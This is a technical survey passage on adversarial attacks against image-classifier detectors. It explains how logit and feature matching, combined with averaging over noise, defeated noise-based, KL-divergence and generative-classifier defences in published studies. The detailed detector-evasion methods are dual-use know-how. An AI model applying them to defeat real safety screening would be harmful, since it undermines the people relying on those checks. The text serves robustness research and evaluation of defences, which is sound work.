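An attacker can also target a representation that no image has produced. The attack in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* accepts any list of numbers as its target, including the average representation of a class. However, an average can be unlike every representation that went into it. Suppose half of the dog photographs have cat, dog and vehicle logits of (4, 7, 0), because the dogs look slightly like cats, and the other half have (0, 7, 4), because a vehicle is in view. Their average is (2, 7, 2). A test that requires the second-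 and third-highest logits to differ by at least 1 accepts all the photographs but rejects the average.

In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) evaded a detector by optimizing adversarial images to match the average logits of the target class. A new detector trained on these images caught 62.7% of such images at a 5% false positive rate. This may be because all images aimed at one class cluster around the same average. Imperfect matching may also have left a trace, and the experiment did not separate the two causes.

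*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) studies attacks that make guard models, which screen images and text for unsafe content, reject harmless images. It criticises matching to a single unsafe image because the altered image picks up that image's particular details and not the general idea of unsafety. This is a problem if the attack has to work in situations the attacker did not prepare for. It matters less for evading a known detector, where copying one natural image's details makes the altered image look natural.

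### When a lower loss means a better attack

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if improving it always makes the attack stronger. With an inconsistent loss, the attack can fail even when the loss reaches its best possible value, so a better optimiser does not solve the problem.

Tramèr and colleagues found that the attack used to evaluate a 2020 defence by Yin and colleagues could improve its loss without changing the label. One version of the defence uses a separate network for each class to score the image. It outputs the class with the highest score and rejects the image if that score is too low. The original attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose an image of a cat scores 5 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck. Raising all three scores by 3 improves the attack's loss from 1 to 4, but the label is still "cat". Tramèr and colleagues instead raised one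 chosen class above the others first and then increased its score further. At a 5% false positive rate, the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 55% to 37%.

Cross-entropy is also inconsistent in the worked example, because pushing the gap beyond 9 improves the loss but gets the image rejected. The matching loss is zero only when the two representations are equal, and the attack then succeeds if the detector accepts the target. The attack also succeeds at every distance below $r$, provided the label has not changed, so the matching loss is consistent in that range.

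When an image's logits are far from the target, reducing the distance may not help the image pass the detector. In the example, an image with logits (2.8, 4.2, 0) is 2.5 from the target, but its gap is only 1.4 and the detector rejects it. An image with logits (3, 8, 2) is 3.5 away, but its gap is 5 and it passes. Reducing the distance from 3.5 to 2.5 could therefore turn a successful attack into a failed one.

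The second of these images also shows that matching can waste part of the perturbation bound. Its logits are the target's with 2 added to each. This difference affects neither the gap nor the label, but matching would still perturb the image to remove it. If the bound is tight, an attack designed for the specific test may succeed where matching fails. Yao and colleagues included logit matching among the losses their tool could choose, but they credit the tool's improvements on three detectors to other attacks. This is only weak evidence against matching, because the search ran at most 64 trials for each attack in a sequence.

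An attack can still succeed with an inconsistent loss. EMPIR, another defence from 2020, takes a majority vote among three networks. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities, even though an attack needs to fool only two networks to win the vote. Their attack reduced EMPIR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1.5%.

### What has to be true

The argument assumes that the detector's output depends on the image only through $\phi(x)$. A detector that adds noise to the pixels and runs the classifier again violates this assumption, because it also uses the representations of noisy images. Two images can have matching representations that differ once noise is added, as happened with the medical images of Shams and colleagues. The argument also fails for a detector that runs its own network on the pixels, unless the attacker matches activations in that network too.

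The detector must also accept the target, and the classifier must give it the label the attacker wants. Finally, a close enough match must exist within the perturbation bound, and the optimiser must find it. Factorisation guarantees neither of these last two conditions. Adversarial training, for example, makes close matches harder to find.

An attacker can usually tell which assumption has failed by running the detector on the target and measuring how far the copy still is from the target. If the detector accepts the target but rejects a poor copy, the match may not be close enough. If it keeps rejecting almost exact copies, either $r$ is extremely small or the detector uses information that the attacker has not matched.

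## Matching logits against tests that add noise

Matching logits does not guarantee that an adversarial image will evade a detector that adds random noise to the image and runs the classifier again. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) proposed such a detector in *The Odds are Odd* and reported that it caught 99% of adversarial images. Two research groups then independently defeated it by matching logits.

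### How noise moves the logits

Roth and colleagues started from the idea that random noise should partly undo an adversarial change, because an attack tunes its change to one exact image. If an attacker has altered a photograph of a cat so that the classifier labels it "dog", adding noise should lower the dog logit and raise the cat logit. Noise also shifts the logits of a natural dog photograph, but usually not towards any particular class.

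Their measurements on CIFAR-10 fitted this idea. An image altered by PGD within 8/255 was about 13 times closer to its original than to any other image in the dataset. When the researchers moved away from the altered image in random directions, the probability of the original class rose. They describe adversarial images as lying in narrow cones surrounded by the original class. But the original class did not regain the highest probability, so a defender can't recover the right label just by adding noise, and the detector instead looks for the drift toward the original class.

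Write $z(x)_j$ for the logit of class $j$, $y$ for the label that the classifier gives to image $x$, and $i$ for any other class. The detector computes

$$\bar{\Delta}_{y,i}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[\big(z(x+\eta)_i - z(x+\eta)_y\big) - \big(z(x)_i - z(x)_y\big)\Big]$$

where $\eta$ is random noise and $\mathbb{E}_\eta$ is the average over many draws of it. The result is positive if noise moves the logits away from the label $y$ and towards class $i$. On CIFAR-10 the detector makes this comparison for each of the nine other classes, and it rejects the image if any of the nine results exceeds the threshold $\tau_{y,i}$ for that pair of classes.

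Noise moves some pairs of logits more than others, depending on how easily the classifier confuses the two classes. Roth and colleagues therefore standardize each result using the mean and standard deviation for that pair on the training images, but an attacker can ignore this step.

The full version of the detector uses uniform, Bernoulli and Gaussian noise at several strengths, with 256 noisy copies of the image for each combination of type and strength. It reaches a verdict for each combination and goes with the majority. Checking one image can take thousands of runs of the classifier, though the researchers found that a single well-chosen kind of noise with fewer copies worked nearly as well and was about ten times faster.

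The drift also tends to point to the image's original class, so Roth and colleagues trained a small classifier for each label to correct the network's prediction. On their best CIFAR-10 network, the corrected labels were right for 92.7% of PGD images.

### Sensitivity to noise and excess confidence

Tramèr and colleagues split the statistic into two parts to find out what a successful attack would need:

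$$\bar{\Delta}_{y,i}(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[z(x+\eta)_i - z(x+\eta)_y\big]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{z(x)_y - z(x)_i}_{s_2}$$

The term $s_2$ is the gap between the two logits on the submitted image, which is large if the classifier is very confident. The term $s_1$ is the negative of the average gap on the noisy copies, so it is large and positive if noise often changes the label. Their sum is the average amount by which noise reduces the gap.

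The following invented figures show how different images fare when the label is "dog", the other class is "cat" and the threshold is 2.

| Image | Gap without noise ($s_2$) | Average gap with noise ($-s_1$) | $s_1 + s_2$ | Detector's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural dog photograph | 5 | 4 | 1 | accepted |
| Cat altered by ordinary PGD | 28 | 12 | 16 | rejected |
| Cat altered as little as possible | 0.2 | −4 | 4.2 | rejected |
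| Cat altered by PGD with EOT | 30 | 20 | 10 | rejected |
| Cat altered by logit matching | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | accepted |
| Cat altered by logit matching with EOT | 4.8 | 4.6 | 0.2 | accepted |

Ordinary PGD again makes the gap far too wide. In the table, the classifier still labels the altered cat a dog after noise, and by a wider margin than it does a real dog photograph. The detector rejects the altered cat because noise has removed 16 points of the gap. It would not reject an image for high confidence that survived the noise, but noise removes most of the confidence that PGD produces.

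Consistent with this, Roth and colleagues had found that the average distance to the nearest class boundary was 0.37 for their PGD images and 0.27 for natural ones. They could therefore rule out the explanation that the detector catches PGD images because they lie too close to a boundary.

That explanation does hold for attacks that look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, such as Carlini and Wagner's. These attacks stop just across the boundary, where $s_2$ is close to zero. A little noise moves many of the copies back across, which makes $s_1$ large. The detector caught 91.6% of Carlini and Wagner images at a false positive rate of 4.8%. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) later calibrated on PGD images and compared this detector with several others on Carlini and Wagner images. This detector did best on CIFAR-10.

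In a linear classifier, confidence and resistance to noise both increase with distance from the boundary, as Tramèr and colleagues point out for logistic regression. If the noise averages to zero, the average noisy gap equals the gap without noise, so the statistic is zero for every image. The detector can only work because a deep network's logits curve around the image. An adversarial image lies near a narrow peak of its wrong class's logit, so adding noise lowers that logit.

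An attacker therefore needs an image on which the classifier's confidence and resistance to noise are about the same as on a natural image. Neither ordinary PGD nor a smallest-change attack is designed to produce such an image.

### Why the detection rate is 99% in one source and 71.4% in another

Hosseini and colleagues say the detector catches 99% of adversarial images at a 1% false positive rate, while Tramèr and colleagues write that its creators claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. Both figures come from the paper by Roth and colleagues. They refer to the same kind of network, a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, but to different attackers.

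| Attacker | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs ordinary PGD and ignores the detector | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| Knows the detector and averages PGD over 100 noisy copies | 71.4% | 4.5% |

The paper's introduction makes the two figures easy to confuse, because it states that even an attacker who knows of the defence cannot evade it, then gives the 99% figure as an example. The relevant figure for a white-box claim is 71.4%.

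The detection rates also understate the difference between the two attacks. Roth and colleagues allowed less than 1% false positives in the main experiment, but up to 5% when they tested the attacker who knew the defence. With the stricter thresholds, the detector would have caught at most 71.4% of that attacker's images, and probably fewer.

Even so, a detection rate of 71.4% looked like progress in 2019. Roth and colleagues compared it with an earlier detector that randomly switches off parts of the network. Carlini and Wagner had fooled that detector 98% of the time. On two smaller CIFAR-10 networks, the new detector caught 75.5% and 81.3% of the images made by an attacker who knew about it.

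That attacker used EOT and drew its noise from the same source as the detector. Roth and colleagues also tried differentiating through the statistical test itself, but found this worked less well.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, EOT fell short because the researchers applied it to the ordinary loss. Averaging over noise makes the wrong label more stable, which lowers $s_1$, but minimizing cross-entropy still increases confidence, so nothing keeps $s_2$ near its natural range. In the table above, PGD with EOT raises the average noisy gap from 12 to 20, but the gap without noise is 30 and the detector still rejects the image. Cross-entropy is therefore an inconsistent loss against this detector too. More steps do not help; Roth and colleagues found that the detection rate for ordinary PGD hardly changed between 10 and 1,000 steps.

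### Copying the logits of one image

Tramèr and colleagues changed the loss and tested the detector on CIFAR-10 using its creators' released code, with a wide residual network and a perturbation bound of 8/255. For each class they picked one natural image as the target, $x_t$. To attack an image from another class, they used PGD to minimise $\lVert z(x') - z(x_t) \rVert_2^2$, the squared distance between the logits of the altered image $x'$ and those of the target.

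A small value of this loss keeps $s_2$ close to the target's. If the two logit vectors are a distance $d$ apart, the gap between any two logits can differ from the target's by at most $\sqrt{2}\,d$. For example, if $d$ is 0.5 and the target's gap is 5, the copy's gap is between 4.3 and 5.7. The loss doesn't contain $s_1$, and the attacker never runs the detector while making the image.

The attack fooled the classifier every time. With a single source of noise, the detector caught 17% of the altered images. With ten sources, it caught 10%, even though it needed thousands of noisy copies of each image. Tramèr and colleagues link the lower rate to the thresholds, which the defender has to reset when combining ten sources to keep the false positive rate fixed.

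Matching only the logits computed without noise evades most of a test based on noise, perhaps because the drift depends on the size of the gap as well as on how fragile the image is. Suppose noise removes half of the gap in every adversarial image. An image with a gap of 28 then loses 14 points, and one with a gap of 5 loses 2.5. If an attacker keeps the confidence modest, the drift can stay within the natural range even if the image is more fragile than a natural one.

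Some matched images were still too fragile, like the medical images of Shams and colleagues. To deal with this, Tramèr and colleagues applied EOT again, this time to the matching loss. The term for the noisy copies is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\,\lVert z(x'+\eta) - z(x_t)\rVert_2^2 = \lVert \mathbb{E}_\eta[z(x'+\eta)] - z(x_t)\rVert_2^2 + \mathbb{E}_\eta\,\lVert z(x'+\eta) - \mathbb{E}_\eta[z(x'+\eta)]\rVert_2^2$$

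The first term on the right is the squared distance between the average noisy logits and the target's logits. The second measures how much the noisy logits vary between draws. Minimising the sum moves the noisy logits towards the target's and makes them vary less. If the logits without noise are also close to the target's, the gap is nearly the same with and without noise, and the statistic is close to zero.

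The detector caught none of the resulting images, and the classifier mislabelled all of them. The 0% detection rate is below the detector's false positive rate, so the altered images passed more reliably than natural ones. A likely reason is that noise usually makes a classifier slightly less confident about a natural image, whereas this attack optimizes its images to prevent that drop in confidence.

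Both attackers averaged over noise, but they averaged different losses. Tramèr and colleagues conclude more generally that EOT is not enough against a randomised defence unless the attacker also adapts the objective.

### Copying the average logits of a class

A defender might respond to that attack by also rejecting images that are unnaturally stable. The Logit Mimicry Attack, which Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran had published in July 2019, would be harder to stop this way because it also imitates the natural drift.

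Their targets are not individual images. For each class they computed two profiles from natural images: the average logits without noise and the average logits with noise. The attack then minimises a weighted loss of the form

$$w_1\, d\big(z(x'),\, p_t\big) + w_2\, d\big(z(x'+\eta),\, \tilde{p}_t\big)$$

where $p_t$ is the target class's profile without noise, $\tilde{p}_t$ is its profile with noise, and $d$ is a distance between logit vectors. A parameter α, which they set to 0.25, controls the balance between the two terms.

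Suppose natural dog photographs have average cat, dog and truck logits of (1.5, 7, 0) without noise and (2, 6.2, 0.3) with noise. Noise shrinks the gap between the dog and cat logits from 5.5 to 4.2, a drift of 1.3. An altered cat photograph that matched both profiles would have the same drift, so a test for too little drift would not flag it.

Hosseini and colleagues tested the attack on the original detector and on their own improved version. The improved detector replaces the fixed thresholds with a classifier trained to tell natural images from adversarial ones by their logits, and it caught ordinary attacks better than the original. Neither detector caught more than 2.2% of the mimicry images at a 5% false positive rate. When the researchers attacked noisy inputs with the ordinary loss, the detectors still caught the resulting images, which fits the explanation Tramèr and colleagues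 gave for why EOT failed.

Working independently, one group copied the logits of single images and the other copied class averages. In both cases, once the loss covered noisy copies, the detectors flagged adversarial images less often than natural ones. The choice of target therefore mattered little against these detectors.

### Retraining the detector

Neither detector had been trained on mimicry images. Hosseini and colleagues trained a new detector on such images, and it did much better, catching 62.7% of them at a 5% false positive rate. When they adjusted the images to lower the new detector's score, it caught only 1.7% at the same false positive rate. In a batch of 1,000 natural and 1,000 of these adjusted images, it would reject about 50 of the natural ones and 17 of the adversarial ones, so a rejected image would more likely be natural than adversarial.

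Next they repeated the cycle, retraining the detector on new adversarial images and then attacking it again:

| Detector | Detection rate before a direct attack | Detection rate under a direct attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on mimicry images | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| After 25 rounds of retraining | 83.1% | 2.9% |

Retraining raised the detection rate by 20 percentage points on images that the attacker had not adapted to the latest detector, but by only 1.2 points under a direct attack. A defender who tested only on the unadapted images would conclude that the detector was becoming much safer.

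Hosseini and colleagues concluded that statistics of the logits cannot be used to detect adversarial images. Their evidence is strong for ordinary classifiers whose weights the attacker knows. Even after 25 rounds, the retrained detectors had not found a pattern in the logits that an attacker could not remove.

The experiment is weaker evidence about logit-based detection in general, because it used only one way of retraining and kept the same classifier throughout. Another detector might succeed even though these 25 rounds failed. Tramèr and colleagues expected their own attack would probably fail if the detector used an adversarially trained classifier.

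The retraining results also provide little evidence about matching itself, because the images that reduced the detection rate to 1.7% and 2.9% came from attacks on the detector, which need its gradient. A detector trained on images made by matching alone had already caught almost two-thirds of such images. Matching single natural images, as Tramèr and colleagues did, might have left less of a pattern to learn, but neither group tested this.

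### Other networks and less informed attackers

Logit matching does not always fool the classifier as reliably as it did for Tramèr and colleagues. *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes the same attack, without EOT, on three other networks. At 8/255, a CIFAR-10 network still labelled 46.3% of the altered images correctly. Two ImageNet networks labelled 9.4% and 0.8% correctly.

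Sabour and colleagues had also found low-resolution images harder to match. But on the same dataset and with the same bound, the wide residual network mislabelled every altered image, so image size cannot be the whole explanation. The network, the choice of targets and the optimisation details may all have contributed, and the 2022 experiments do not separate their effects.

Unlike the detector by Roth and colleagues, the one in those experiments uses the classifier's gradients to measure how nearly linear its response is around the image. It detected 23.8% of the matched CIFAR-10 images at a 1.5% false positive rate. The altered image's logits do not determine those gradients, so matching the logits does not guarantee that the image will pass.

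All of these attackers knew the classifier's weights. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested the detector by Roth and colleagues against attackers who didn't know them. Such an attacker sends images to the defended classifier, trains a substitute network on the labels it returns, makes adversarial images for the substitute and submits them to the classifier. Averaged over attackers with different amounts of training data, the share of adversarial images handled correctly was 19.3 percentage points higher with the defence on CIFAR-10, but only 2.3 points higher on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

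*Beware the Black-Box* suggests that the gain on CIFAR-10 occurs because the attacker gets no class label for an image the detector rejects, and so loses a training example for the substitute. The detector may thus hinder an attacker with limited knowledge even though it fails in the white-box setting. However, the attackers in this study used ordinary attacks on their substitutes, not logit matching, so the results don't show whether an image whose logits were matched on a substitute would also pass the real detector.

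Researchers still propose tests that add noise. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* applies one to chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of the retina. The test adds Gaussian noise to an image eight times, takes the median change in the classifier's output, and rejects the image if that change is more than twice the standard deviation found on natural images. Across three networks and four attacks, it caught 94.8% of adversarial images on average and wrongly rejected 3.0% of natural ones.

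The attacks in that evaluation stopped as soon as the label changed, which tends to leave an image near the decision boundary. The paper asserts that nobody can craft an adaptive attack on the method, but it reports no attempt to do so. Its classifiers have a single output that separates healthy from diseased, so an attacker using logit matching with EOT would have to match only one number on each noisy copy, compared with ten on CIFAR-10.

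## Matching class probabilities against tests based on KL divergence

A detector can also compare an image's class probabilities with those that natural images of the same class usually receive, typically by measuring the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them. Images that the network classifies with unusually high or low confidence stand out. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defence of this kind. They failed when they tried to minimise the divergence directly, but succeeded by matching values that the network computes before the probabilities.

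### Measuring the difference between two sets of probabilities

For two lists of probabilities $p$ and $q$ over the same classes, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Each class contributes the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, weighted by its probability in $p$. The sum is zero if the lists are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

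Suppose natural dog photographs have mean probabilities of 0.90 for dog, 0.05 for cat and 0.05 for truck. An overconfident adversarial image gets 0.999, 0.0005 and 0.0005. The dog class contributes 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.999), or about −0.09, and the other two together contribute 0.10 × ln(100), or about 0.46. The divergence is therefore about 0.37 nats.

| Image labelled "dog" | Probabilities (dog, cat, truck) | KL(mean ‖ image) | KL(image ‖ mean) |
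|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.999, 0.0005, 0.0005 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Close to the boundary with "cat" | 0.51, 0.48, 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Close to the class mean | 0.88, 0.07, 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

A threshold of 0.2 in the third column would reject the first two images and accept the last.

The direction matters because the list on the left supplies the weights. The overconfident image stands out because its cat and truck probabilities are 100 times lower than average. In the reverse direction, those two classes have weights of only 0.0005, so the divergence falls to about 0.10. Greater confidence widens the gap between the two directions. If the cat and truck probabilities fall to one in ten billion, the divergence from the mean to the image rises to 1.9, while the reverse divergence stays below 0.11. *When Not to Classify* (2017) uses KL divergence in a different detector, which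 compares the classifier's probabilities with a second set estimated from its hidden activations, and reports that swapping the two sets made detection worse.

### A classifier that models its images

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, combined a KL test with a generative classifier. Where an ordinary classifier estimates the probability of each label given the image, a generative classifier models how images and labels arise together and picks the label that makes the combination most probable. A photograph of a cat with slightly altered pixels is still an improbable picture of a dog, so such a classifier should be harder to fool.

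Tramèr and colleagues attacked the version that its creators had found most robust, called GBZ. It assumes that a hidden list of numbers, the latent vector $\eta$, gives rise to both the image $x$ and the label $y$:

$$p(x,y,\eta)=p(\eta)\,p(y\mid\eta)\,p(x\mid\eta)$$

The classifier has to estimate $\eta$ from the image. It does so separately for every class $k$:

1. A neural network called the encoder takes the image and the class $k$, and outputs the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution of latent vectors.
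2. The classifier draws ten latent vectors at random from this distribution.
3. For each latent vector, one decoder network reconstructs the image and another outputs logits for the label.
4. The classifier gives each latent vector a score made of four terms.
5. It averages the exponentials of the ten scores and takes the logarithm. The result is the logit for class $k$.

With $x^*$ for the reconstructed image and $y^*$ for the decoded logits, the score is

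$$-\lVert x-x^*\rVert_2^2\;-\;\mathrm{CE}(y^*,k)\;+\;\ln p(\eta)\;-\;\ln q(\eta\mid x,k)$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second is the cross-entropy for class $k$, which is large if the decoded label disagrees with $k$. The third is higher for latent vectors that are more probable under the model's general distribution. The last corrects for drawing the vectors from the encoder's distribution, $q$, instead of from that general distribution. Because the draws are random, one image can get different probabilities on different runs.

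This worked on MNIST, but two fully generative versions labelled fewer than half of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Li and colleagues therefore passed the CIFAR-10 images through part of VGG16, an ordinary classifier with 93.6% accuracy, and gave the generative classifier the activations from an intermediate layer. Its encoder and decoders worked with these VGG features instead of pixels, which raised accuracy to around 90%.

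### The KL test and its creators' own attack

Li and colleagues proposed three detectors. Two reject images to which the generative model assigns a low probability, and the third is the KL test. For each class $c$, the defender averages the probabilities of its training images to get $p_c$. The detector rejects an image with predicted label $c$ and probabilities $p(x)$ if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_c\,\|\,p(x)\big) > \bar d_c + \alpha\,\sigma_c$$

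where $\bar d_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of this divergence over the training images of the class. The defender chooses $\alpha$ so that the detector rejects 5% of natural training images.

The test did well against attackers who ignored it. With GBZ on MNIST, it caught 90% to 92% of the successful PGD images at every perturbation bound. On CIFAR-10, with features from VGG's ninth convolutional layer, it caught 90% to 99.6%. It was much weaker on a task with only two classes, aeroplanes and frogs, where it caught 32% to 40%.

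The researchers also attacked the classifier and detector together, adding a penalty to the loss whenever the detector's score exceeded its threshold. With a bound of 0.2 on MNIST, an attack that ignored the detector reduced GBZ's accuracy to 35.5%, and the KL test caught 91.4% of the successful images. With the penalty, accuracy was 45.0% and the test caught 91.5%. The penalty weakened the attack on the classifier without helping it evade the detector. Li and colleagues took such results as a sign that this attacker could not defeat both at once.

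Another possible explanation is in the published formula, which computes the penalty for the image's correct label, whereas the detector uses the predicted label. If the code followed the formula, reducing the penalty would have moved a cat image's class probabilities back towards the average for cats, the opposite of what the attacker needed.

### One score term out of four

Tramèr and colleagues tested the defence with its creators' code and models, using perturbation bounds of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They suspected that the original attacks were weak, because accuracy had not fallen to zero even under unreasonably large bounds. More PGD steps and more random draws did not strengthen the attack, but trying a few thousand random perturbations of each image reduced the MNIST model's accuracy below 50%.

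The cause was variation in the scores between draws of latent vectors, not sensitivity to noise in the image. The scores varied so much that the model mislabelled even an unaltered test image 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could therefore get a wrong label by submitting the same image repeatedly. If each submission had an independent 5% chance of a wrong label, 20 submissions would produce at least one error 64% of the time. The defender can reduce the variation by drawing more latent vectors, but classification then takes longer.

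To find a more reliable attack, the researchers compared the four score terms for the correct class with those for other classes. Only the cross-entropy of the decoded label differed much. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so terms that are nearly the same for all classes have almost no effect on them. The reconstruction term, which was supposed to lower the probability of "dog" for a cat image altered to be classified as a dog, therefore seems to have contributed little to the choice of label.

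Tramèr and colleagues then used PGD to increase only the cross-entropy for the correct class. They drew 100 latent vectors at each step, a form of EOT, and tested the resulting images on the original model with ten latent vectors. Accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Although this attack was not designed to evade the detector, the KL test detected only 20% of the MNIST images and 10% of the CIFAR-10 images.

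Neither paper explains why the test caught so few of these images after catching over 90% of earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, an attack without any matching already produced a wrong label and evaded the detector at least about 85% of the time, which limits how much of the success here can be credited to matching.

### From decoded logits to VGG features

To deal with the remaining detections, Tramèr and colleagues first minimised the KL divergence directly. This was slow and did not work.

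They next made feature adversaries whose decoded logits, $y^*$, resembled those of a natural image from another class. On CIFAR-10 this attack fooled the classifier and evaded the detector 99% of the time. The researchers then realised that they had overlooked a simpler attack. On CIFAR-10, everything the defence computes depends on the VGG features, so they minimised

$$\lVert \Phi(x')-\Phi(x_t)\rVert_2^2$$

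where $\Phi$ is the part of VGG that produces the features. This succeeded 100% of the time.

The structure of the defence may explain the difference of one percentage point between the two success rates. The decoded logits determine only the cross-entropy term, so the other three terms can still differ from the target's, while matching the VGG features covers all four. The difference is too small to confirm this explanation.

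Li and colleagues had nearly predicted this attack. They described the distance between VGG features as a measure of how similar two pictures look to people, and gave this as a reason the features made the classifier more robust. But they warned that an attacker who knew the whole system might find a tiny pixel change that brought an image close, by this measure, to images of the wrong class.

### The 90% ceiling on MNIST

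The MNIST model takes pixels as input, so it has no VGG features to copy. Tramèr and colleagues report that each MNIST image produced by their matching approach succeeded with 90% probability over the model's random draws.

They thought this limit might come from the model, which also misclassified clean images about 10% of the time. Even a perfect copy of a natural image's internal values would fail that often.

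To test this, they fixed the random seed, so that the encoder's output for an image always led to the same latent vectors. This did not change the model's accuracy. They then ran PGD to increase the cross-entropy for the correct class and stopped as soon as the altered image also passed the detector. The attack succeeded on every image.

The result supports the researchers' explanation that randomness caused the 10% failure rate. But this last attack did not use matching. It ran the detector during the attack and stopped at the right moment, so it doesn't show that matching alone would have reached 100% with a fixed seed. Testing with a fixed seed also doesn't show whether an image could succeed nearly every time against the random model, a question they left open.

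### Why the divergence was harder to minimise

Tramèr and colleagues explain why the direct attack takes so much computation but say little about why it failed. Minimising the divergence requires optimising over all the class scores. With ten classes and ten latent vectors per class, every step runs each decoder 100 times, or 1,000 times if the attacker draws 100 vectors per class. Matching VGG features requires only one pass through part of VGG and no random draws.

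They give the usual reason that matching works, which here is that images with equal logits have equal divergence from the class mean. An approximate match is often enough. If an attacker copied the logits of the image in the table that is close to the class mean, with an error of up to 0.1 in each logit, the divergence would rise from 0.003 to at most about 0.01.

The rest of the explanation is inference. One likely obstacle is saturation, which occurs when softmax gives one class a probability of almost 1. Large changes in the logits then barely change the probabilities. For a KL loss, saturation can make the gradient tiny, depending on the direction. With $q$ for the image's probabilities and $p$ for the ones the attacker wants, the gradients with respect to logit $z_i$ are

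$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)}{\partial z_i}=q_i-p_i \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)}{\partial z_i}=q_i\left(\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}-\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)\right)$$

Suppose a cat photograph has cat, dog and truck logits of 12, 0 and 0, and the attacker wants to match the mean class probabilities of dog images. For $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$, the gradient on the dog logit is −0.90, large enough to be useful. For $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$, it is about −0.00009, because the formula multiplies by the image's own tiny probability for "dog". Tramèr and colleagues do not state which direction they minimised.

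Even $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ has a small gradient if the attacker copies the probabilities of one very confident image. Suppose the dog logit is 12 for the target and 30 for the altered image, and every other logit is 0. Both images have a dog probability of almost 1, so the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ with respect to the altered image's dog logit is only about 0.00001. The squared distance between the logits has a gradient of 36 with respect to the same logit.

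PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so a small gradient does no harm if it is calculated exactly, but random draws can obscure it and rounding can turn it into zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports attacks in which the gradient at the softmax layer was exactly zero, and attributes this to 32-bit arithmetic. The smallest positive number in that format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so a class whose logit is more than about 104 below the highest one gets a probability of exactly zero. Yu (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, also identifies rounding and numbers too small to represent as major sources of error in cross-entropy gradients. Neither work examined the generative classifier, so its failure under direct minimisation may have had another cause.

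Another defence that Tramèr and colleagues broke provides indirect support. It assigns an image to the class whose fixed reference vector is nearest to the image's features. Its highest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200. Ordinary attacks that used softmax reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 24%, and dividing the logits by a large constant to reduce saturation lowered accuracy only to 18%. When the researchers instead minimised the squared distance to the wrong classes' reference vectors, accuracy fell below 0.5%. They concluded that softmax cross-entropy is hard to optimise when logits differ greatly. Saturation was probably not the only problem, since dividing the logits helped so little.

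Knowledge distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a larger one, involves a similar choice of loss. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, found that small networks learned better by minimising the squared difference between logits than the KL divergence between probabilities. They also proved that first dividing both networks' logits by a larger constant brings a KL loss closer to matching logits. *Enhancing Logits Distillation with Plug&Play Kendall's τ Ranking Loss* (2024) points out that KL divergence largely disregards classes with small logits. The parallel is loose, since distillation adjusts a network's weights over many images, while an attacker adjusts the pixels of one image.

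### A newer test with a formal guarantee

Researchers still propose detectors based on KL divergence. *KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) applies it to a hidden layer's activations, scaled to sum to 1. The detector finds the class whose average activations are closest to the image's, first by KL divergence and then by counting the activations that differ by more than a threshold. It rejects the image if the two methods pick different classes. On CIFAR-10, against PGD with a bound of 2/255, the best version caught 97% of adversarial images in one experiment and 71% in another that counted only images the detector had accepted before the attack.

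Li and Shoukry also proved that, under certain conditions, no attack can make both methods pick the same wrong class. One condition is that the attack changes no activation by more than 3/16 of its original value. A successful matching attack would normally break this condition, since it replaces most of the source's representation with the target's. An exact copy of the target's representation would pass the test whenever the target does. The experiments used standard attacks, not matching attacks, so they do not show how closely an attacker could copy a target's representation on this network.

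## Matching hidden activations against detectors that read them

A classifier can mislabel an adversarial image while many of its hidden activations still reflect what the image shows. A detector can compare those activations with the ones that natural images of the predicted class usually produce. Such detectors caught nearly all standard attacks in their creators' tests, but attackers have since defeated several of them, some by copying natural activations and others by more direct means.

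### What an ordinary attack leaves behind

Sabour and colleagues found that images optimised only for a wrong label share many active units with their source. In *FDA*, Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu (2019) examined how much usable information about the source survives in such images. They attacked ImageNet classifiers with several versions of PGD whose losses depend only on logits or probabilities.

They first reconstructed images from the activations of a VGG16 classifier, layer by layer. For an image that PGD had pushed towards its least likely class, the reconstructions closely resembled those of the unaltered source, and the original class stayed fairly high in the classifier's ranking. On ResNet-152, with a perturbation bound of 4, this attack moved the original class from first place to about 90th out of 1,000 on average. A version using Carlini and Wagner's loss moved it only to about 22nd.

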